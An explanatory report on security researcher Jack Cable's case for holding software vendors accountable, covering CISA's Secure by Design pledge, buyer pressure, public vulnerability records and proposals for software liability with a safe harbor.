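# Jack Cable on Software Vendor Accountability and Liability

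## Who Jack Cable is and why he says the market rewards insecure software

Jack Cable is a security researcher who argues that software makers, rather than users, should answer for flaws the makers could have prevented. He taught himself to code in middle school and came to security by accident. He recounted in Intel's *Inside CISA* that in high school he noticed he could take money from other people's accounts on a cryptocurrency website by sending them a negative amount. The site had a bug bounty program, a standing offer to pay outsiders who report flaws, and it paid him for the find. He has since found more than 350 flaws at hundreds of companies, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's profile *Jack Cable*. After winning the Hack the Air Force contest, he went to work for the Pentagon's Defense Digital Service. He studied computer science at Stanford, advised the Senate's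 homeland security committee as a fellow, and then became senior technical adviser at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends the federal government's civilian networks and helps protect power, water and other critical infrastructure. At CISA he helped lead Secure by Design, a campaign to get companies to prevent entire classes of flaws before a product ships, and created its voluntary pledge. He left in January 2025 and co-founded Corridor, where he is chief executive.

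Corridor sells a remedy for the problem Cable describes, a product that gives AI coding tools security instructions and checks their work as they write. The company raised $5.4 million in its first funding round, according to Axios' *Corridor raises $5.4M, hires Alex Stamos as security leader* (2025). In March 2026 it announced that it had raised another $25 million at a valuation of $200 million (Corridor, 2026). If vendors had to pay for insecure code, Corridor would presumably find more customers. But Cable was already making most of the argument in 2023, before the company existed, as a government official speaking for CISA. The commercial interest bears most directly on his claim that security does not slow a company down.

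### The argument

Cable gave a full version of his argument on May 28, 2025, at a congressional hearing at Stanford, which the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Innovation Nation* (2025) records. He began by saying that most attacks exploit either a preventable vulnerability (a flaw that lets an attacker break in, steal data or cause damage) or an unsafe default setting.

Many of these flaws are old. In SQL injection, an attacker enters database commands into a form that expects a name or a search term. It is a vulnerability class, meaning a family of flaws with one cause, which one change of method can prevent together. SC Media's *CISA's Secure by Design Principles, Pledge, and Progress* (2025) noted several hundred new cases of SQL injection and cross-site scripting, another old class, in the first three months of 2025, although programmers have had the common defenses since the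 early 2000s. These counts don't measure what share of attacks depend on such flaws. On that point, Cable's written statement cites only a Harvard Business Review article on ransomware. Jeanette Manfra of Google Cloud, testifying beside him, agreed that attackers still rely on well-known vulnerabilities.

A vendor can change a product once for everybody, while customers have to protect themselves one at a time, and many of them are schools, hospitals and small firms with no security staff. This is the least disputed part of the argument. Even Steven Lipner, who opposes using tort law to improve software security, says the vendor is in a better position than the user to deal with vulnerabilities (Lipner, 2024).

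When CISA pressed companies to build safer products, they often asked who would pay. Cable answered in ISC2's *CISA Wants Customers to Shift Cyber Burden to Suppliers* (2023) that customers already pay, through ransoms, breaches and the extra security products they buy. He told the committee that regulation adds to the imbalance between vendors and customers because cybersecurity rules almost always bind the banks and hospitals that use technology rather than the companies that make it, though he gave no count of such rules.

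Together, these steps leave a vendor with little reason to spend money on security. The committee's chairman, Mark Green, a physician who had run a health care company, said he would probably go out of business if he put a faulty medical device into 200,000 people. He asked why a vulnerable app was no big deal. Cable agreed that this was unfair and said that nobody holds software companies responsible for such flaws.

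### The default password

His main example is the default password, which comes with the product and which the customer is supposed to change. In late 2023 hackers affiliated with Iran's Revolutionary Guard Corps broke into industrial controllers made by the Israeli company Unitronics. These small computers run equipment at sites such as water plants, and their default password was "1111". In *Exploitation of Unitronics PLCs used in Water and Wastewater Systems* (2023), CISA told utilities to make sure they were not still using it.

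A utility could have prevented the break-in by changing the password. This is a small job on one controller, but every customer has to know about it and remember to do it. CISA's *How Manufacturers Can Protect Customers by Eliminating Default Passwords* (2023) concludes from years of evidence that relying on thousands of customers to do this does not work. The manufacturer can remove the problem for all of them by giving each unit its own password, supplying one that stops working after setup, or requiring somebody to be physically present when the device is first configured. CISA concedes that some products cannot accommodate these methods. Neither the agency nor Cable estimated how much they would cost.

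The response to the attacks illustrates the imbalance. Unitronics fixed the flaw in one new version of its software. For users who could not install that version, CISA's *Unitronics Vision and Samba Series (Update A)* listed ten things to do, including changing the passwords, putting a firewall in front of the controller, backing up its programming and checking that outside contractors had done the same. Even users who could install the new version had to do so themselves. When a vendor fixes a product after selling it, customers still have work to do, which is why Cable stresses that products should be "secure by default", with the safe settings already on and at no extra charge.

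Andrew Garbarino, the New York congressman who chaired the cybersecurity subcommittee, liked the idea but said a company should not have to answer for users' mistakes, such as clicking on a bad link. He also worried that people who believe a product is secure will stop being careful.

Cable accepted that there is a balance to strike, but replied that cars come with seatbelts and airbags at no extra charge. A maker could likewise ship each product with a random password, as many already do. He granted that customers can change the settings, and that at some point the result is out of the maker's control. But he had in mind simpler cases, where customers are exposed as soon as they take the product out of the box and connect it.

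Cable's answer deals well with passwords but only partly with clicks. In the same reply he recommended turning on multi-factor authentication by default, which requires a second proof of identity and so limits what a thief can do with a password that a user has given away. It does little against a click that runs a malicious program, and he did not address Garbarino's worry about carelessness. His car comparison also leaves some responsibility with users, since a seatbelt protects only people who fasten it. A random password is more like an airbag because it protects users without any action on their part.

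A later attack supports both men. On December 29, 2025, saboteurs struck at least 30 wind and solar farms in Poland. The farms kept generating electricity, but grid operators lost contact with them. Investigators at Poland's national response team, in CERT Polska's *Energy Sector Incident Report*, found default log-ins on one kind of device after another. Most of the farms used Hitachi controllers with an account actually named "Default", through which the attackers loaded corrupted software that left the machines restarting endlessly. Newer versions of the controller could check that an update was genuine, but the owner had to switch that check on, and nobody had. (A separate flaw would have let the attackers get around it anyway.)

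The facts so far support Cable's case, but the owners and installers had also left the farms' remote-access gateways open to the internet without multi-factor authentication. One type of Hitachi relay would have disabled its default account automatically if the installers had followed the manufacturer's recommendations. The attackers also tried and failed to break into control computers that had non-default passwords, and left those machines undamaged.

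Changing the password did work, but the communication devices at every affected farm still had their default log-ins. CERT Polska examined only sites that the attackers had hit, so its findings cannot show how common this is elsewhere, but they fit CISA's view that instructions to customers are a weak defense. The case also raises the role of the installer, who appears in neither Cable's account nor Garbarino's and who may be the only person ever to touch the settings. *Poland Energy Sector Cyber Incident Highlights OT and ICS Security Gaps*, in Manufacturing Business Technology, reports that American officials afterwards again advised operators to change default passwords, and to make installers and suppliers enforce the change in future.

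### Why buyers do not punish careless vendors

In most markets, a customer who keeps getting hurt by a product switches to a different one. Economists have an explanation for why this may not happen with software, and it partly overlaps with Cable's. It goes back to George Akerlof's 1970 paper on the market for "lemons", or bad used cars, in which sellers know the quality of what they sell and buyers do not.

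In *Lemons and Liability*, a talk at the Black Hat security conference, Daniel Woods applied it to two imaginary software vendors. One spends $200,000 on its product, including security reviews throughout development and a bug bounty program. The other skips these measures and spends $100,000. Suppose the products are otherwise identical and each vendor expects 1,000 customers (a number added here for illustration). To cover its costs, the careful vendor must charge $200 a copy and the careless one $100. Buyers who could see the difference would pay the extra $100 if it prevented more than $100 of expected losses, but buyers who can't see it choose the cheaper product. If the careful vendor matches the lower price, it loses $100 on every copy and eventually drops the security reviews or leaves the market.

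Cable talks more about who bears the harm from insecure software than about whether buyers can judge its security. At CISA, though, he urged customers to ask vendors for a security roadmap and a list of the components in their software, which would make little sense if buyers could already judge the product. DFRLab's *Design Questions in the Software Liability Debate* (2024) includes both problems in the usual case for government action, that buyers cannot evaluate security and that makers pay little when it fails.

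On Cable's account, better-informed customers would help but would not be enough to fix the market. Better information might be enough if buyers suffered all the harm from insecure software, because those who could judge a product would then pay for security. But a hospital's patients and a town's water customers did not choose the software, and even a well-informed buyer may spend too little to protect them. Most of Cable's examples involve this kind of harm to others, and in 2023 he added harm to national security, which private buyers also leave out of their decisions.

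In *Realigning Incentives to Build Better Software*, Biczók, Romanosky and Liu (2025) emphasize the same cause as Cable. They argue that the main reason commercial software is less safe and secure than other durable goods is that consumers, not developers, bear most of the harm. In their view, vendors therefore have every incentive to rush poor software to market and no incentive to improve quality control.

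Saying that vendors have "no incentive" goes too far. Woods found that 23% of software products for protecting individual computers came with a warranty under which the vendor pays if a customer suffers a breach. He reads these warranties as an expensive way for good vendors to stand out. The small print weakens them (one $5 million guarantee shrinks to $250,000 for customers with 500 terabytes of data or less), and people who buy security products are unusually interested in security. Still, some vendors find it worth paying to prove their quality.

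### Does security slow innovation?

Woods's example assumes that security costs the vendor something. Yet Cable also told the committee that secure design does not stifle innovation and that "the opposite is true". In his written statement, he made the milder claim that there does not have to be a trade-off. He reasons that security is part of software quality, so the design decisions that make a system safer also produce better code that is cheaper to maintain. As further evidence, he pointed to the more than 300 companies that had signed CISA's pledge, but the number of signatures doesn't measure how fast those companies release products.

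At CISA in 2023, Cable accepted that secure design is neither free nor cheap and said only that it was better in the long run, counting ransoms and breaches among the costs it avoids. His remarks suggest that the vendor pays early, while much of the saving comes later and goes to customers. This is consistent with his view that vendors' incentives need fixing, since vendors would adopt secure design out of self-interest if it saved them money from the start. But it also gives a company in a hurry a reason to put security off.

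Green said that being first to market brings a financial advantage and that the race to get there results in vulnerabilities. He said he had always wanted to beat his own competitors. He then asked about training, and Cable did not return to the race in his answer.

Research on software security treats this market pressure as real. *Fundamental Challenges in Cybersecurity and a Philosophy of Vulnerability-Guided Hardening* (2024) lists time to market as the vendor's concern and low cost as the customer's. *Merchants of Vulnerabilities* (2024) cites a 2006 model in which a software company weighs releasing early with more defects against the cost of patching them later. The company in that model is a monopolist, so a vendor can have an incentive to ship early even without competitors.

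Manfra gave the best reply at the hearing when she said Google had proven that a company need not sacrifice speed for security. Cable has praised Google's approach, which is to give developers tools and programming languages that make certain classes of vulnerability impossible to introduce, so the safe way of working is also the easy one. But Google has worked on this for about 20 years and can afford to build its own tools. Manfra acknowledged that the necessary change of mindset might sometimes have to come from outside a company.

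A new firm can get part of the benefit cheaply by starting with a modern language and a web framework that has safe defaults, but a firm with millions of lines of old code cannot. Cable considers flaws in how programs handle memory the most dangerous class, and in Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA's Jack Cable Discusses US Push for More Secure Software* he called them a "decades-long problem". His claim is therefore more convincing for products not yet built than for the old systems that much critical infrastructure runs on.

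He also has the most at stake in this claim. He cited his experience building a company as evidence to the committee, and that company, Corridor, promises customers security without slower development. Corridor's 2026 announcement quotes several customers saying they ship quickly and safely. Neither the announcement nor his testimony compares release times with and without the security work.

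## The Secure by Design pledge and pressure from buyers

CISA's campaign relied on persuasion rather than regulation, so Cable asked vendors for a public promise. On May 8, 2024, 68 companies signed the pledge he had created. In CISA's announcement, he said that every software manufacturer has a responsibility to protect its customers and that he hoped all of them would follow. The pledge has seven goals:

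- get more customers to use multi-factor authentication
- reduce default passwords
- reduce at least one whole class of vulnerability
- get more customers to install security patches, for instance through automatic updates
- publish a policy that lets outsiders test products and report flaws without legal threats
- file prompt public records of serious flaws, with their root causes
- give customers the logs they need to work out what an intruder did

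A signer promised to make a good-faith effort toward these goals over the following year and to report any measurable progress publicly. CISA's *Secure by Design Pledge* leaves the company free to choose which products to start with and which class of vulnerability to work on. The company can show progress on multi-factor authentication by publishing adoption figures, but also by joining discussions of long-term standards and explaining how they will help. The disclosure policy is the easiest goal to check, because a company either publishes one within the year or does not.

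The pledge is not legally binding, and a company that did nothing faced no penalty. CISA states that it "does not enforce nor verify adherence". It only encourages signers that make no measurable progress to explain what they tried.

CISA's original version of the pledge contained firmer commitments, but industry executives pushed back, Cybersecurity Dive reported in April 2025. In The Record's *CISA's Jack Cable on secure-by-design pledge progress*, Cable said the goals had to be ambitious enough for CISA and comfortable enough for companies to sign.

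The pledge also excludes physical products, such as the water plant controller in Cable's main example. It covers software sold to organizations, though makers of physical products may report progress if they like. The controller's manufacturer could apparently have signed the pledge and still shipped the device with the password "1111".

### What the signers did

By October 2024, 248 companies had signed the pledge. In April 2025, Cybersecurity Dive put the number at more than 250, while Nextgov/FCW's *CISA officials who led Secure by Design initiative resign* (2025) put it at "some 300". Cable told Congress the next month that it was over 300. An undated version of CISA's *Secure by Design Pledge Signers* lists 267. The counts may differ because they were made at different times.

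Far fewer companies reported results. In October 2024 Cable knew of about 15 reports of concrete, measurable progress, and said this exceeded expectations. CISA's *Secure by Design Progress Reports*, also undated, lists only ten companies and omits Okta and Sophos, which both described their progress to reporters.

The largest number comes from Amazon Web Services, which said in The Record's *These major software firms took CISA's secure-by-design pledge* that since April 2024 nearly 700,000 customers had enrolled in multi-factor authentication for the first time. This is a real change in customers' behavior, but the count starts before the pledge opened. In July Amazon began requiring multi-factor authentication for administrator accounts, which probably explains part of the increase. Its security chief said the company was already "well aligned" with the pledge when it signed.

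Okta, which sells log-in systems, reported that 91% of its customers' administrators used multi-factor authentication. It gave no earlier figure, so it is unclear whether use had increased. Fortinet turned on automatic updates for its entry-level devices and said this had measurably increased patching, but did not say by how much. Microsoft began requiring multi-factor authentication for users of three cloud services. It also started filing public records of critical flaws in its cloud products, which the pledge does not require when customers have nothing to patch. Sophos said it had met the core requirements of all seven goals, though it had made multi-factor authentication mandatory before signing.

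All of this is self-reported, and much of it might have happened anyway. The best sign that the pledge itself made a difference is a modest remark by Okta's security chief, who said the commitment had led the company to find exceptions in its default settings, which it planned to close.

Cable had foreseen the problem of companies assessing their own progress. He wanted a civil-society organization to do it instead, because he thought CISA should not both run the pledge and judge the results. He also declined to remove laggards from the list of signers, so that customers could see who had failed to report. But CISA's progress page names only the companies that did report, so a customer has to compare two lists to find those that did not.

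Data on attacks cannot settle the matter either. *CISA review makes the case for eliminating vulnerability classes* (Zorz, 2026) describes the agency's review of vulnerabilities in fiscal years 2024 and 2025, which found that most compromises came from opportunistic criminals scanning for known flaws in insecurely written software. This finding supports Cable's claim about preventable attacks better than the article on ransomware he cited to Congress. The review also found that 41.5% of the entries in CISA's catalog of exploited flaws belong to types that have ranked among the 25 leading software weaknesses nearly every year since 2019. Those figures are discouraging, but the catalog does not separate the pledge's signers from other vendors, and many of the flaws are presumably in code written before the pledge existed.

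### Does a voluntary pledge reach the right companies?

The main objection to the pledge is that it binds only the companies willing to make it. The House Committee on Homeland Security's *Design vs. Default* (2025) records a December 2024 hearing at which Bennie Thompson of Mississippi pointed out that the program had no enforcement mechanism and urged his colleagues to examine the limits of voluntary measures. Garbarino, by contrast, said the initiative had worked because it was voluntary, and that the government would risk losing companies' cooperation if it imposed requirements they could not meet.

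The signers' own accounts support Thompson. Several of the companies with the most to report had met some of the goals before they signed. A vendor that saves money by skipping security reviews has little reason to sign, or it can sign for the publicity and do nothing. Jon Clay of the security firm Trend Micro told The Record that the signers were a very small fraction of the world's developers.

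Cable defended the pledge on the grounds that it let companies make incremental improvements faster than before. CISA held monthly meetings where signers explained to about 150 people, under rules of anonymity, how they had worked toward a particular goal. The signers included Amazon, Google and Microsoft, where changing one default setting can protect a vast number of customers. These benefits make the pledge worth its low cost, but they don't answer the objection that the companies most in need of pressure could ignore it.

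Cable does not present the pledge as sufficient. In *The Product Security Imperative*, a conference talk on the pledge's first year, Cable (2025) argued that getting rid of old, preventable flaws requires shifting liability onto manufacturers.

### The departures from CISA

The pledge had no penalties, so it depended on people at CISA to keep asking companies what they had done. Bob Lord and Lauren Zabierek, the other two senior advisers who led the campaign, announced on April 21, 2025, three months after Cable left, that they were taking the Trump administration's offer of deferred resignation. The first signers' year under the pledge was due to end 17 days later.

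In March, the software trade group BSA had already asked the White House to end "quasi-regulatory actions in cybersecurity", though it did not name Secure by Design. CISA's acting director, Bridget Bean, said the agency remained committed to the principles but that its approach would "evolve".

In his May testimony, Cable said CISA had lost "its very best" and that the exodus of technical staff, some of them his former colleagues, made the country less secure. In October 2026, Geller described the agency as still recovering from major workforce cuts (*CISA promises proactive defense in new strategic plan*, 2026). A month later, the president's nominee for director avoided senators' questions about budget, staffing and priorities (Geller, *Trump's CISA director pick ducks questions about budget, staffing, priorities*, 2026).

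In its August 2026 review, CISA still urges software makers to eliminate common classes of vulnerability and to publish plans for the rest. But Cable had also spoken of a tougher second year, in which signers would have to eliminate some of the practices on CISA's list of bad practices. The three people who had led the campaign were gone before that year began.

Lord and Zabierek have continued their work outside government, first at the Institute for Security and Technology and then at their own nonprofit. In *Introducing the Software Safety Institute* (2026), they argue, much as Cable does, that the industry's incentives reward speed to market over customers' safety. An independent group like this could do the judging that Cable wanted to keep separate from CISA, but it would have no more power than CISA had to compel vendors to answer.

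### Secure by demand

Customers can refuse to buy, a power that CISA lacked. CISA called using this power "secure by demand", and Cable gave Congress two examples.

In April 2025 the chief information security officer of JPMorganChase published a letter to the bank's suppliers. As Cable summarized it for the House Committee on Homeland Security, the officer wrote that outside software suppliers were enabling cyberattacks and urged them to put security first. A bank of that size can get a vendor's attention when a school district cannot, and the district benefits too if the vendor improves the product it sells to everyone. But Cable mentioned no deadline or penalty in the letter, and a supplier has less reason to listen if it knows the bank would find it hard to switch.

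His other example is the federal government, which he thinks should lead by changing what it asks of vendors. Current rules, he said, mostly cover how a software company protects itself rather than how secure its product is. He compared this to checking that a factory has locked its doors without testing what it makes. A vendor could pass such a check and still sell a program with SQL injection flaws. A vendor's own security does matter, since an intruder in its systems can tamper with the software it ships, but checking it reveals little about mistakes the vendor's programmers make.

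Cable called CISA's existing form, on which vendors attest to their own secure development practices, a good start. He wants purchasing rules to add measures of results, taken from the pledge and from CISA's list of bad practices. The pledge suggests some candidates:

- how many of a vendor's products still have default passwords
- what share of users have multi-factor authentication turned on
- what share are running a patched version
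- how the root causes of its flaws change over time

This would make some of the pledge's goals binding on vendors that want federal business, but not on others. Manfra, of Google Cloud, also favored using federal purchasing power. She compared software to a microwave oven, which buyers know has passed tests even if they can't describe them. Google would presumably do well under such a system because it has a long head start.

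*Security by Design in Perspective* (Ghaffari-Tabrizi, Sherman and Rosenzweig, 2025), which drew on two years of research for the legal publication Lawfare, highlighted how hard it is to develop metrics for secure design. Cable met the same problem at CISA. He told The Record that no single source of data showed whether a company had removed default passwords or reduced a class of vulnerability, so the agency had to rely on what companies published. A purchasing agency can check for default passwords by inspecting the product, but it would find it much harder to confirm that a vendor had eliminated a whole class of flaws.

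### Public records of flaws

Cable strongly emphasizes the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) program partly because it gives buyers outside evidence. The program gives each publicly disclosed flaw its own record, which can include the type of mistake that caused it. When vendors provide that information, buyers can see whether a company keeps shipping the same preventable error, which eases the "lemons" problem.

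Easterly and Cable (2025), in *Advancing Secure by Design Through Security Research*, compare software with aviation, where federal investigators publish the root cause of every accident and manufacturers learn from it. (Jen Easterly was CISA's director when Cable worked there.) They complain that software vendors disclose flaws inconsistently and often omit the details. They propose that Congress let the Federal Trade Commission require vendors above an unspecified size to file a record for every flaw that could have affected users' security.

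The proposal goes well beyond the pledge, which calls for records only of serious flaws that customers must patch or that attackers are already exploiting. It would also impose a legal duty, whereas Cable had previously asked for a promise. He was calling for this within about three months of leaving CISA.

If reporting is voluntary, an honest vendor that reports 50 flaws looks worse than a secretive one that reports five. Easterly and Cable warn against shaming vendors for disclosure, and CISA notes that a company's count may rise at first as it improves. But buyers who want a quick comparison may well count records. Requiring all large vendors to report would narrow the gap between honest and secretive ones. A company that searches harder for flaws will still find more of them, so the types of flaw are a fairer guide than the total.

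A flaw can be recorded only if somebody has found it, and Cable wants legal protection for researchers like himself who look for flaws. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to access a protected computer without authorization, and many software licenses forbid customers to take a program apart to see how it works. The Justice Department has a policy against charging good-faith security researchers, but Cable told the committee that researchers should not have to depend on prosecutors' discretion. He and Easterly want Congress to exempt good-faith research by law, as Belgium, France and Lithuania have done.

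In return, researchers would use noninvasive methods, go only as far as needed to prove a flaw exists, and give the vendor reasonable time to fix it. The vendor could not demand permanent silence. Cable has an obvious interest in this protection, but buyers would also benefit because they would no longer rely on the vendor alone to disclose its mistakes. He and Easterly also contrast this approach with China's, which compels researchers to report flaws early to the government.

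Cable also asked Congress to give the CVE program a permanent legal basis under CISA. *Planned NDAA amendment would codify CISA's role in cyber vulnerability program* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported in June that lawmakers planned to propose this as an amendment to the annual defense bill, after a contracting failure in 2025. Cable had also acknowledged in 2024 that the standards for identifying which software a CVE record refers to needed work. CISA published a plan to improve the program's data in September 2026, but *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program* (Starks, 2026) reported that outside experts objected that the plan still did not deal with how records identify software. Buyers cannot compare vendors reliably if the records do not clearly identify their products.

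### Market incentives as the next step

In October 2025 Cable and another former CISA official called for market incentives as the next step in spreading secure design. Cable described secure by demand as "one angle" and said that the more customers press their vendors, the better (Beard 2025, *Former CISA officials call for market incentives as next step*).

It seems right to call pressure from buyers one angle. Buyers can reach vendors that would never sign a pledge, but they will mostly press for the security they need. Patients and water customers also bear the harm, but they have no purchase to withhold. When Garbarino asked in May whether the incentive should be a carrot or a stick, Cable's answer included public and private purchasing power and legal liability. Liability could apply even if no customer had asked for a safer product.

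## Cable's case for software liability with a safe harbor

Software liability would make vendors legally responsible for the harm their insecure products cause. Lawyers and security experts have argued about it for decades. Objective 3.3 of the White House's *National Cybersecurity Strategy* made it federal policy in March 2023, two years before Cable raised it with Congress.

### The 2023 strategy

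The Biden administration wanted a new law because vendors usually escape liability by contract. They license software rather than sell it, and the license typically offers the product "as is", so the customer bears any losses. Older law rarely helps, for reasons Pell and Dempsey (2024) discussed in *Jim Dempsey on Standards for Software Liability*. A merchant who sells goods implicitly promises that they will work as they should. But that rule covers sales rather than licenses, courts disagree about whether software is a good or a service, and the words "as is" usually cancel the promise. According to Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work*, makers of physical products relied on similar disclaimers until courts rejected them.

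Customers can still try to sue. In 2023 criminals used an SQL injection flaw in MOVEit, a file-transfer program made by Progress Software, to steal data from many organizations. Dark Reading's *Software Security* reported that Progress faced a class action for negligence and breach of contract but had so far avoided liability for its customers' losses. Progress intended to collect on a $15 million insurance policy.

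The administration promised to work with Congress to shift liability onto companies that fail to take reasonable precautions, while granting that even the best security programs cannot prevent every flaw. Its plan had four main elements:

- Vendors with market power could no longer disclaim all liability by contract.
- Software for specific high-risk uses would have to meet a higher standard of care, meaning the level of caution that the law expects.
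- A safe harbor would protect companies that develop and maintain their products securely. It would draw on current good practice, such as the Secure Software Development Framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and change as methods improve.
- Responsibility would not fall on the open source developer of a component that somebody else builds into a commercial product. (Open source software is code that anyone may use and modify.)

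The law firm Morrison Foerster's *The Biden Administration’s National Cybersecurity Strategy Calls for a Shift* notes that the strategy left out most of the detail. The follow-up plan was modest, and under it the Office of the National Cyber Director would hold a legal symposium to compare possible approaches, according to Cyber Policy Portal's *Explore approaches to develop a long-term, flexible, and enduring software liability framework*.

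### What Cable proposed

Cable raised liability at the May 2025 hearing only in answer to Mark Green's question about faulty medical devices and vulnerable apps. He recommended pressure from customers first, then told the House Committee on Homeland Security that "we need to consider a software liability regime" that would hold manufacturers responsible for preventable vulnerabilities. He said the regime should include a safe harbor so that manufacturers have a standard they can meet.

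Cable's word "consider" was cautious, and his opening statement and written testimony asked Congress for several other changes without mentioning liability. An automated summary of his conference talk a month before the hearing suggests that he argued for liability more firmly there. Green was at least as willing as Cable to support liability. Later in the hearing he said that it "has to play a role", and joked that his lawyer friends' jaws would be on the floor to hear an emergency physician say so.

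Cable did not refer to the 2023 strategy at the hearing. Infosecurity Magazine mentioned it when introducing an interview with him at CISA, but his answers dealt with guidance and the voluntary pledge. In the podcast *Three CISA Senior Advisers on Secure by Design* (December 2023), Rosenzweig, Cable and colleagues discussed what research would help CISA define a standard for secure design, which a liability law would also need.

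Cable and the White House both support liability for careless vendors and protection for careful ones. The White House would hold a vendor liable for failing to take reasonable precautions, while Cable would hold it liable for shipping a product with a preventable vulnerability. A vendor that trains its programmers and reviews their code may have taken reasonable precautions and still ship a preventable SQL injection flaw. Whether that vendor pays would depend on the safe harbor, but Cable did not describe what a vendor must do to qualify for it. He said only that he wanted "some baseline" and not an unreasonable standard.

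Cable did not discuss disclaimers, but his proposal would need to limit them, because vendors could otherwise disclaim the new duty in their next license. He did not suggest a higher standard for high-risk uses, though most of his examples are hospitals, schools and critical infrastructure. His answer also did not mention open source developers. At CISA he had said that manufacturers who build open source code into their products are responsible for helping to sustain it, which fits the White House's view that the commercial company should carry the burden.

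Andrew Garbarino asked Cable who would hold companies accountable and whether the penalty would be financial, and Cable replied by talking about default settings. He has not said how to tell preventable flaws from unpreventable ones, whether courts or an agency would enforce the rule, whether a hospital's patients could sue as well as the hospital itself, or how much a vendor would have to pay. These questions are not new, and DFRLab surveyed 123 articles on software liability to compare their approaches to the basic design choices.

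### Dempsey's floor and safe harbor

Jim Dempsey, a policy adviser at Stanford, has worked out a scheme that would answer several of them, though Cable has not adopted it. Dempsey thinks every legal theory of software liability eventually has to face the question "How buggy is too buggy?" His paper *Standards for Software Liability* answers it by sorting flaws into three groups.

The floor is a list of things that no product should contain. Dempsey's examples include default passwords, path traversal (which lets an attacker reach off-limits files by manipulating directory names) and buffer overflows (in which a program writes data past the end of the memory set aside for it). He expects the list to have between two dozen and a hundred items, and would draw on a catalog of common weaknesses kept by the MITRE Corporation, a government contractor. A vendor whose product contains anything on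 the list would be liable almost automatically.

For flaws not on the list, a court would apply the test for defective design that it already uses for cars and toasters. The customer would have to show that the vendor did not use a reasonable alternative design that would not have cost much more, and that the product was unreasonably dangerous as a result.

The safe harbor limits this second kind of liability. A vendor that followed sound development practices would not have to pay for a hard-to-detect flaw that got through anyway, but it would still be liable for any flaw covered by the floor. Cable has not made this choice, which is important because a safe harbor that excused every flaw a well-run company shipped by mistake could protect vendors from liability for exactly the old, preventable flaws he complains about.

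Under Dempsey’s proposal, Congress would pass a law. Livesay (2024) reported in *Stanford’s Dempsey calls for mix of legislation and standards* that regulators would help write the minimum standard by looking at which flaws attackers routinely exploit. Companies would then enforce the standard through private lawsuits, mainly against other companies. Dempsey doubts that any agency has the expertise or money to enforce it, and business customers currently bear most of the losses.

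### One hospital, two breaches

Suppose a hospital buys a remote-access device that has the same default password on every unit. The hospital never changes the password. An attacker logs in and locks the hospital's records, and the hospital loses $2 million.

Under a typical license today, the hospital would absorb the whole loss. Under Dempsey's scheme, it would have to show that the attacker got in with the default password and that the break-in caused the loss, but not that the vendor was careless. The vendor would surely reply that its manual told customers to change the password. A court could account for that by dividing the loss. If it assigned a quarter of the blame to the hospital, the vendor would owe $1.5 million. *On Software Liabilities* (Schneier, 2024) repeats an argument Schneier first made in 2003, that the vendor and the network's owner should share the cost, which the owner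 now bears alone.

Now suppose the hospital had changed the password, and the attacker got in through a new kind of flaw that nobody knew how to prevent. The liability floor would not cover this flaw. The hospital could not point to a reasonable alternative design because none existed, so it would lose the case and bear the $2 million itself. The vendor would not be liable under Cable's test either, since the flaw was not preventable. It would hardly need the safe harbor, except perhaps to end the lawsuit sooner.

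The difficult cases lie between these two. Suppose the attacker used a buffer overflow in a product with millions of lines of old code. The flaw was in one sense preventable, since programmers have known about buffer overflows since the 1970s and modern languages prevent them. Dempsey put them on his floor in 2024. But in *The MAGA Case for Software Liability*, Dempsey (2025) accepted that even Google has hundreds of millions of lines of code in the older languages and that rewriting it all is unrealistic. He suggested that vendors should at least take partial measures, such as confining risky parts of a program so that a flaw in one cannot damage the rest, and that the right answer may depend heavily on context.

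That sounds more like the design test than an automatic rule. A strict floor would expose nearly every maker of older software to lawsuits, but a generous safe harbor could excuse the kind of flaw Cable considers most dangerous. His word "preventable" does not resolve this, because it leaves out the cost of prevention.

The cost of security rewrites may be falling. In June 2026 Cable told a House subcommittee that AI can now do in weeks, for thousands of dollars, rewrites that once took years and cost millions (transcript in Hendrix, 2026, *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security*). He gave no worked example, and he has a commercial interest in the claim. But if he is roughly right, courts applying the design test would find a reasonable alternative in many more cases, and vendors of old software would lose their best excuse, that rewriting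 it costs too much.

### Resistance from vendors

Green told the hearing that some of the biggest technology companies in the world "do not want product liability". Jeanette Manfra of Google Cloud agreed that vendors need "some accountability mechanisms", but she also wanted customers to be accountable for using products correctly, and she did not endorse lawsuits.

Self-interest explains some of this opposition, but vendors also have a serious argument that liability would encourage secrecy. Reed (2023) quotes Ryan Kalember, an executive at the security company Proofpoint: "The threat of liability will always discourage transparency." This argument is awkward for Cable because he also wants vendors to publish the root cause of every significant flaw. Under a scheme like Dempsey's, a vendor that publicly attributed a flaw to SQL injection would give its customers' lawyers most of their case.

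Congress could make those records compulsory, as Cable and Jen Easterly have proposed for large vendors. It could also reserve the safe harbor for companies that disclose promptly. Neither measure would fully solve the problem, because a vendor that fears lawsuits can look less hard for flaws. Legal protection for outside researchers, which Cable has also proposed, would help more, since a vendor cannot control what they find.

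Lipner (2024), in *Incentives for Improving Software Security*, would rely on vendors disclosing how they develop their software instead of on lawsuits. Dempsey sees a weakness in process-based standards. Developers following them generally identify the risks and then address them, so a developer that underestimates the risks can justify weak protection. Disclosure also depends on customers reading and acting on it.

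### Is the standard too vague?

A vendor cannot easily comply with a rule if it does not know what the rule requires, and people could argue for years about what "preventable" and "reasonable" mean. Dempsey takes this objection as seriously as opponents of liability do. He notes that before the federal government set safety standards for cars, courts spent decades working out the rules case by case. Juries make the problem worse because they usually answer yes or no without giving reasons, so other companies learn little from the verdict. Dempsey prefers rules that an engineer can check, like the one requiring a lawnmower's blade to stop within three seconds.

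Schneier has more faith in the courts. They already decide cases about car crashes involving several drivers, bad roads and bad weather. He argues that nobody excuses restaurants from all responsibility for food poisoning just because they can't eliminate every risk. He is right that complexity alone is no reason to exempt vendors from liability, but his examples come from fields where courts have long experience.

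One difficulty with a floor is that understanding a type of defect does not mean being able to find every instance of it, as Robert Thau pointed out in a comment on Schneier's post. A vendor can find default passwords by checking its own products, but SQL injection is harder to rule out because one careless line among millions is enough to cause it. Still, Dempsey reports that Google's safer programming tools have nearly eliminated SQL injection in software built on them. It seems sensible to start the floor with flaws that vendors can reliably find or rule out, and to add others as the methods improve.

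### How much should a vendor pay?

Even a perfectly clear standard would not settle how much a vendor should owe in damages. In *The Problem of Liability Overexposure for Software*, Musser (2025) argues that proposals for software liability have mostly neglected what happens after a vendor loses in court, and that a single mistake could bankrupt even a large company.

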